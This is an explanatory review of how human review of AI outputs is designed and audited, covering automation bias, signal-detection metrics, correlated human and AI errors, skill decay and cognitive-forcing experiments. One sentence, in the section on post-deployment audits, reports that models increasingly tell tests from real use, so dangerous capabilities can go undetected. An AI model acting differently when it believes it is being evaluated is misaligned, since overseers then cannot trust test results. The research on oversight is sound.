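# Making human review of AI work: design patterns and audits after deployment

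## What a human in the loop is for and how the arrangement fails

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential work keep a person in the process to check it, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked the suspicious areas, and a loan officer looks at an applicant's computed credit score before signing. Companies and lawmakers both treat this arrangement as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies promise in their policies that someone reviews every output before it reaches a customer, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes. A reviewer is a person whose task is to check the AI's outputs or actions. Appointing one is easy, but getting them to catch errors is harder, and how much harder depends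 on the details of the job.

### In the loop and on the loop

Strictly speaking, in a human-in-the-loop system a person must approve, choose or correct an AI output before it takes effect, as when a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms. In a human-on-the-loop system the AI runs by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when an operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives both examples and compares the driver to a gate and the operator to a switch. The difference is whether the AI's action goes ahead if the person does nothing. A short window in which to veto an action can look like a request for approval, but it puts the person on the loop, because the action goes ahead unless they object.

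One person can hold several of these positions at once. A driver who confirms lane changes may also be able to override the car's choice of route, but emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct.

People can also review an AI's answers after users receive them. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who read students' anonymised chats with an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. A student has already read a bad explanation by the time a tutor spots it, so the review can only improve later answers. Baum and Laux count this as on-the-loop work too.

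A person whose approval is required can click "approve" on every decision without examining it, which is commonly called rubber-stamping. That person is in the loop by definition but, as Baum and Laux argue, provides no oversight. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give the example of SCHUFA, a German firm that sends banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. The banks formally made the lending decision, but they relied on the score so heavily that the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

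Designers therefore have to decide how a reviewer takes part, and a design pattern is a reusable arrangement of task, screen, workload and authority that sets this out. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the range with a route planner. It can show the driver one route to take or leave, offer several to choose from, or ask questions throughout the calculation, such as when the driver must arrive and who is coming along, so that the answers shape the result. They favour the last arrangement because it gives the person the most influence, though they accept that after a long exchange it is difficult to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. They also discuss three patterns that Andersen and Maalej described in 2024 for systems in use. In these, the person makes the final choice based on a recommendation, handles the cases that the machine cannot do reliably, or accepts or corrects each output.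 None of the three lets the reviewer simply abort the task, which is a curious gap because recognising that an answer is wrong is often easier than producing the right one.

A post-deployment audit is a planned check of whether human review catches errors and prevents harm when a system is in real use. Such audits are needed partly because testing before release has become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Testing a model alone also can't show how its reviewers will behave.

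### Three aims and three layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they name three ways to achieve this, from least to most difficult.

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. This requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely.
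- Error detection: a person identifies faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, and on what the person can do about them.
- Synergy: a person steps in on wrong outputs and leaves the good ones alone, to the point where human and AI together do better than either would alone.

Human reviewers can detect errors without achieving synergy with the AI. A radiologist who catches half of the software's mistakes but overturns an equal number of its correct readings does not increase the total number of correct readings. To show synergy, an evaluator needs to compare the joint performance of the people and the AI with that of the AI alone and with the unaided baseline, which is how well the same people perform without the AI.

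Gaube and colleagues also distinguish doing the work from overseeing it. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the task layer consists of the software, the emergency clinicians who use it and the hospital's clinical protocols. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who monitors the software's performance. This layer usually needs to be divided into three parts. In real-time oversight, someone corrects the report on one patient before it does harm. In systemic oversight, a developer notices over many patients that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces regulations and contracts, for instance by ordering that retraining.

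The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers. These documentation exercises were useful for finding gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether anyone caught more errors afterwards.

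### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions a person must meet for their oversight to reduce risk.

The first condition is causal power, which means the person can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier. The condition is not met if the stop button does not work or if the workplace routinely ignores the reviewer's objections.

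Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it. A person who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may lack that knowledge. Seeing the AI's answer first can also distort what the person notices. For example, a judge who has just read a high risk score tends to pick out the facts that agree with it.

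Self-control means the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Because the design of the job causes this, even a conscientious employee fails to meet the condition.

Finally, fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use overrides against highly ranked applicants of colour. More ordinary conflicts of interest probably matter more often. A personnel manager whose job is to invite the strongest-looking candidates has a reason to overlook an unfair shortlist, and a reviewer who must file a report after every override has a reason to accept the system's output.

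On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacked any of these therefore does not deserve the blame when something goes wrong, but often receives it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

An auditor can use the conditions to decide what to examine. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, since a stop button and an admissions committee have different requirements. But two people can agree that a reviewer needs sufficient time per case and still disagree about whether thirty seconds is sufficient, so somebody has to measure what reviewers catch in that time.

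### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with power, information and good intentions can fall into automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook problems it fails to flag.

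*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no alert system, so having the system seems to have made them less vigilant. If we treat all errors alike and take the percentages at face value, the software still does more good than harm unless it is wrong in about four or more cases out of ten.

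Experience partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are not a reliable estimate of what would happen in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and a product that erred on three scans in ten would probably not stay in use for long.

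Training people about AI does not make them immune to its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and does not show how the physicians would have done without AI advice.

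Part of the difficulty is that when a system rarely errs, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, as Sterz and colleagues point out. If nothing bad happens for long enough, this habit becomes what Parasuraman and Manzey named "learned carelessness".

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had traced the problem further back, to how engineers divide up the work. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

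Taking over requires more skill than usual because something unusual has happened, but skills fade without use. An operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect, make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from the plant or from their own poor control. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who must act immediately doesn't have that time.

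People also have trouble monitoring an automated system. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide better or faster than a person. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

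She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggests that operators take hands-on control for a period in every shift or practice on simulators. She rejects artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, arguing that they would stop trusting the system. Anyone who plants known errors in live work to test reviewers has to answer that objection.

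Part of Bainbridge's argument about process control seems to apply to AI. About thirty years after she made it, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies in three other domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The World Economic Forum now makes the same point about AI, that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising work the AI now does. Some of the original argument does not transfer, since a loan officer, for example, has no valve to overcorrect and can usually take another minute. The claims about fading knowledge and wandering attention seem to apply better, as does Bainbridge's worry that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned in manual work, which their successors will never have had.

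### Where arrangements break

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* reports that one of its authors advised more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and several times heard developers say that a given problem would be the user's mistake and so not their responsibility. Partly in response, Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories instead of treating them all as human error.

Machine failure covers wrong or unexpected outputs, as when an Uber test car's software misclassified a pedestrian before a fatal crash in 2018.

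The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 illustrates three further categories of failure. The cathedral's alarm was simple by computing standards, but it relied on people to confirm what it detected. The workflow caused delay because the employee on duty, alone and on the third day of the job, had to phone a guard, who had to make a six-minute climb to the attic before anyone called the fire brigade. The interface was also at fault, since the message read "fire" without giving the exact location, and the guard went up to the attic of the adjacent sacristy. Outside pressure contributed too, because fire alarms in France never notify the brigade automatically, a practice meant to prevent false callouts. Nobody called the brigade until more than thirty minutes after the first detection.

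Chiodo and colleagues illustrate human failure with an incident at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, when two men brought in firearms. The AI-powered scanner had flagged both for a second check, but nobody passed a metal-detecting wand over them. Early accounts blamed human error. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards may have been tired, and may have lost faith in the scanner because almost everyone it flagged carried no weapon. If so, the human failure stemmed from the machine and the workflow.

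That overlap is typical, as most accidents will fit several categories. The categories are also based on consultations, earlier literature and a handful of accidents, so they don't show how often each failure occurs. They are therefore more useful as a checklist for designing a review process than for assigning the cause of an accident afterwards.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To learn whether a particular reviewer is any good, someone has to count. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the job as a signal detection task, a framework from the psychology of perception. Each output is wrong or correct, and the reviewer rejects or accepts it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The prevalence of errors is then 5%, and the results might look like this:

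| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit: 40 | Miss: 10 |
| Output is correct | False alarm: 95 | Correct acceptance: 855 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 95 of 950, or 10%.

Now take a stricter colleague who catches 45 of the 50 errors but also rejects 190 correct outputs, for rates of 90% and 20%. Is the colleague better at the job, or just quicker to say no? Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", separates the two:

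d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. The original reviewer's d' is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and the stricter colleague's is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. They tell wrong outputs from correct ones equally well and differ only in their readiness to reject. A manager can shift that readiness with an instruction, but raising d' generally requires better information, more skill or more time.

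A d' of zero means the person rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. Someone who rejected 135 of the 1,000 outputs at random would catch about 7 of the 50 errors and have the same 13.5% override rate (the share of cases in which the decision departs from the AI's output) as the original reviewer. The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether review works.

Plain accuracy is also misleading because a reviewer who accepts everything can score higher than one who catches errors. Accepting everything is the right call on 950 outputs, while the original reviewer is right on 895, catching 40 errors but wrongly rejecting 95 good outputs. The original reviewer is still worth having if a missed error does more than about 2.4 times (95/40) the damage of a false alarm.

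All these figures depend on someone knowing which outputs were wrong. A biopsy may settle that in a medical study, but in hiring, people may disagree on what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the AI selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which the system's provider may have defined as unfair. By that standard, a reviewer who approves the shortlist has missed an error. But it is unclear whether the provider's definition binds the employer who uses the system, and under a more lenient definition the reviewer was right to approve the shortlist.

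## What models of checking predict, and what tests before release leave out

Designers have to choose how people will review an AI system's work before the system has any users. At that stage, nobody can count the errors a reviewer catches or misses, even if everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Formal models can help because they show what follows from a few stated assumptions about the machine and the person checking it, but their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

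### Stopping, choosing and answering

Chiodo and colleagues describe reviewed systems as oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer it receives. Here the oracle is a person. The developer controls the program but not the person's answers, which may be wrong or change from one day to the next.

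What matters in this model is the number of real queries. A query is real if different answers would leave the machine with different sets of possible outputs. A program that requests confirmation and then produces the same result whatever the person types has made no real query, even if the person could have stopped it. This gives three setups:

- Trivial monitoring: the machine makes no real queries, so the person can only let it proceed or stop it.
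- Endpoint action: the machine makes one real query at the end of its work, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- Involved interaction: the machine makes several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can affect the next question.

The three versions of the route planner match these setups in the same order.

The case for involved interaction is partly mathematical. In endpoint action, the machine must output the person's answer unchanged, while in involved interaction it can process the answer and ask again. With the same person answering, an involved setup can therefore solve every problem an endpoint setup can, and some others. In practice, people can also bring in their knowledge and values before the result is fixed, and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. Twenty yes-or-no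 questions are also much easier to answer than a single menu of the 1,048,576 combinations they cover, although the two are almost equivalent as computations.

But responsibility becomes harder to assign, since even a full log of forty answers may not show which of them produced an unfair result. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable. They suggest that courts could draw on UK cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could establish whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

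The mathematics shows what a system could do with a person's answers, but not how often those answers are right. More questions also create more opportunities for mistakes. If a person answers each question wrongly 2% of the time, independently, a session of twenty questions contains at least one wrong answer about a third of the time. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and bias can build up over a long session, and that observers can mistake a large number of interactions for real influence. Outsiders also have difficulty verifying that a machine uses the answers it collects. A stop button may be enough for a reviewer whose only job is to catch errors, provided the reviewer notices them.

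### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on having AI systems argue against each other, also represents human judgement as an oracle. It assumes that the oracle's answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated, which is convenient for proofs. People who assess human review often make a similar assumption, that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and this can make review look much safer than it is.

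Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewer misses 20% of errors, like the reviewer who caught 40 out of 50. If the AI's errors are no harder to spot than any others, 5% × 20% = 1% of all cases end in an uncaught error. But if the same cues mislead both the AI and the reviewer, such as a harmless shadow on a scan that looks like a tumour, the reviewer might miss 70% of the AI's errors. Uncaught errors would then occur in 5% × 70% = 3.5% of all cases. Review would catch 30% of the AI's errors instead of 80%, and testing the reviewer on errors from another source would not have revealed the problem.

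*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones. Something similar seems to hold in mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

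Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt a language model for diagnosis, they measure how often clinicians and the model are wrong on the same cases, using the hospital's own cases. Clinicians record a diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% overlap is about twice that. The clinician is wrong on 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong, but on less than 9% of the rest.

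Such an audit needs very many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest a possible threshold of rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independent errors would produce. At the example's error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, because each audit would contain only about seven shared errors. With 20,000 cases, the pair would still pass only 60% of the time, and most hospitals probably could not get experts to adjudicate that many cases.

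The overlap can also change once the clinician and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model gave all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured on real data how often people and AI make errors on the same items. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including factual claims and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. A person was still a better complement than a second AI, because the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared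 with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

People who had help from the AI were less likely to correct it. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Gemini helped by dividing each task into smaller parts. With that help, people's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose slightly. The researchers do not treat these comparisons as causal. They also chose tasks that models find difficult, so the percentages will not carry over to ordinary work. But an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the large drop in how often people corrected the AI's errors.

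A reviewer who works from the same instructions as the AI cannot catch some of the errors they share. If a specification for a payment system leaves out the requirement for a spending limit, a program without one meets the specification, and a reviewer who compares the two will approve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that only the requirement's owner can decide what it should have been.

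### How long it pays to check

A reviewer's miss rate also depends on how long they look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who receives a draft that is wrong with probability q and spends V minutes checking it. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. A worker who knows q and wants to lose as little time as possible overall should check for

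V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R),

and should not check at all if q is below q†.

In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if the AI errs in 10% of drafts, and for about 4 minutes if it errs in 2%. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI errs so rarely that checking is no longer worthwhile.

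The flat rate depends on κ staying the same. If a better AI mainly stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will take longer to find, and more of them should get through. Doubling κ to 10 minutes in the example raises the share to 1.7%.

Workers who trust the AI too much look more productive. In the example, once the true error rate is above 8.5%, someone who thinks it is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes per draft. But ten times as many errors get through, and the total time lost, including dealing with those errors later, rises by 33.5 minutes. An organisation that wants to skip review altogether should first show that the error rate is below q†. Showing this at 95% confidence takes roughly 3/q† checked drafts with no errors, or 352 in the example.

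Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers that checked financial briefs written by another AI against company filings. When the true error rate was 30% but the reviewer's instructions put it at 3%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from not looking up such a line. Warning the reviewer that the stated rate was unverified made little difference.

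The experiment supports the model's prediction about excessive trust but gives less support to the rest of it. When the reviewers knew the true rate, they looked up either nothing or all nine figures in 96% of reviews, whereas the formula implies a gradual change in effort. Checking all nine always exposed the error, so the experiment could not show whether a careful reviewer misses a constant share of errors. People may behave differently again. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. That fits the model's general idea, but their accounts cannot show how many errors they missed.

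### How a better checker can weaken its backup

The worker in Lijo's model has a fixed ability to find errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider an organisation whose staff lose that ability without practice. The staff and an automated checker look for the same errors, and the checker sometimes breaks down. Evidence from independent sources adds up in units of d' squared:

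d'² = baseline + K + G

The baseline is what people can detect without specialised training, K is their trained skill, and G is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero during a breakdown. d' determines the share of errors the organisation detects when the false-alarm rate is held at 5%.

More evidence helps less when there is already plenty. In Gan and Gan's illustration, which uses a baseline of 0.25, the first unit of skill raises detection from about 47% to 59% with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with a strong one (G = 16). An organisation with a strong checker therefore has less reason to pay for practice and training, even if it bears the full cost of every missed error and foresees that skills will fade. The table shows what happens in the simulation when the checker fails after working for a long time.

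| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no specialised training would catch 12.6%, so the organisation with the strong checker has lost most of its reserve. It recovers because it starts retraining immediately, but a lot can go wrong in the meantime.

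The strong checker is still better on average, so the model does not support buying worse software. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During breakdowns alone, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. The model implies that good everyday results do not show that staff could take over when the checker fails, and that an organisation that needs them to must make this a separate requirement. In the illustration, a rule that staff must always be able to catch half of the errors adds about 15% to costs with the strong checker and nothing with the other two.

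A promise to retrain people after a breakdown would not satisfy such a rule. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation must start with skill 37% above the minimum. Staff can also reject more outputs while the checker is down. In the strong-checker case, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

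Gan and Gan chose illustrative parameters, including a 15% loss of skill per period and a checker that is out of action a fifth of the time, so these percentages are not forecasts. They also assume that people recognise when the checker has failed and that errors are no more common during a breakdown. The second assumption is doubtful for software, where the same update could disable the checker and introduce new errors. They leave out automation bias, so the staff in their model make full use of their own judgement while the checker works.

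The central result fails if skill and the checker reinforce each other, for instance if a specialist gets much more out of the tool's output than a novice can. It can also fail when the organisation allows a false-alarm rate below 2.28% and the checker is weak, because detection is then so low that each additional piece of evidence makes the next one more valuable. If training is cheap, or skills barely fade, the organisation may keep an adequate reserve anyway. There is still little evidence on whether skills fade once AI use is routine, although one colonoscopy study observed lower unaided detection afterwards. Shared errors cause a different problem. If people and the checker rely on the same misleading cues, their evidence does not simply add up.

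### What a test before release leaves out

These models leave important quantities unmeasured, and some recent frameworks call for organisations to start measuring them before release. *VITAL* (2026), which covers AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct evaluation because workload, automation bias or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. Under *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for AI agents in companies, an organisation either measures how often review succeeds or states the rate as an assumption. Both approaches are better than taking review for granted, but reviewers in a test face different conditions from reviewers at work.

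Errors are usually more common in tests than in real use. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a test with 100 errors requires 10,000 outputs, which would take one reviewer about 167 hours at a minute each. Testers therefore have a strong reason to add extra errors. But prevalence experiments have found that people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test with added errors may overestimate the share of errors that reviewers will catch in real use. A longer test with a realistic error rate would solve this but would be expensive.

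Participants also tend to have more time than reviewers at work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts who graded tests to look for an AI's errors were under no direct time pressure, whereas people in *Looks Fine to Me* put finishing the task first when time was short. The AI may also be simulated, as it was in about a third of the studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI. A company can fix much of this by giving experienced staff the actual product, a full queue and a deadline. Incentives are harder to reproduce, because mistakes in a test don't harm patients and managers don't complain when the work is slow.

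People can perform worse in a laboratory test than in their real work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists rate mammograms that they had previously read in the clinic. On average the radiologists had performed better in the clinic, and their results had varied less from reader to reader there. Perhaps they concentrated harder when a patient was waiting for the result. The study concerned reading scans rather than checking an AI, but it is a reason not to treat a laboratory result as a best case.

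Short tests can miss habits that develop with use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks. They questioned it more in the early weeks, but by the fourth week passive agreement had risen from 23.0% to 28.5%. A single session would have missed this modest change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe shortcuts that experienced developers take when supervising coding agents, such as assuming code is correct if it passes automated tests. A trial lasting a few months could probably detect such habits.

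Loss of skill may take longer to appear than any trial before release can last, and it is difficult to measure. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases estimates d' squared with a standard error of about 0.8, but the medium-checker organisation's d' squared would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice. Detecting the decline therefore requires larger or repeated tests of people who are using the system in their work.

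Tests before release cannot include cases or model versions that do not exist yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners described trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and noticing when a model's performance had drifted. The correct answers for live cases also often arrive late or never. The report identifies a gap in research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time.

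A new version of a model can make fewer errors yet make review less effective, if the errors that remain are ones the reviewers also make. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and want a new audit after every material change of version. A hospital can first run the new version silently, on current patients but without showing staff the results. It can then compare the model's errors with its clinicians' errors on realistic cases, but it cannot learn how the clinicians will respond to the model's answers.

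Test participants usually know that someone is assessing them and that there are errors to find, even when the sessions are longer and the workloads heavier. To observe reviewers who are unaware of a particular test, an organisation has to place it inside their ordinary work, for example by planting errors, which it can do only once the system is in use.

A company that releases a system without this evidence can at least record the hit rate it assumes, as *READY or Not* recommends. Suppose it expects the AI to err in 5% of cases and reviewers to catch 80% of those errors. If later checks find mistakes in 3% of approved outputs, at least one of these estimates is wrong, and the company can measure both rates to find out which.

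## Laboratory experiments on what reviewers see and when they see it

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide when the AI is wrong, so they know exactly which errors a reviewer missed. They can also randomly assign reviewers to different screens and keep everything else the same. This makes experiments a good way to compare design patterns, although they share most of the weaknesses of tests before release.

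Much of this research concerns cognitive forcing, which means making reviewers think before they can accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis. Results there have been mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but also a study in which training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

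### The origin of cognitive forcing for AI advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap. It identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

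The experiment compared six designs, and each participant used at most two of them. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the other three, which used forcing, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

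| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, because participants did worse with forcing when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, they then picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also points out that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions. On a rough calculation, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so participants became a little better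 at telling wrong suggestions from right ones but remained poor at it. They also became readier to reject both.

Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying mental effort. Forcing helped people high and low in this trait pick the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only the high scorers improved significantly on the harder task of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, from 2% to 11%.

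Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A manager who chooses a review screen by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore pick a bad one. Professionals may tolerate the forcing designs better than these participants did. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people in medicine or law to accept more friction than consumers do.

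### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the meal experiment cannot show whether answering before seeing the AI's advice works better than having to wait for it or ask for it. The argument for answering first is that people anchor on advice they see early, but if they have already committed to an answer, they can compare it with the AI's.

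Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used simulated court cases to test whether it matters when people see an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability that each defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the participants who made their judgment before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who made it afterwards.

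But the gain did not last once those who had answered first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at this step, which was not significantly different from the 34% among those who had seen the AI's assessment first. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. The AI was wrong in three cases, and 31% of the answer-first group corrected all three, compared with 30% of the others.

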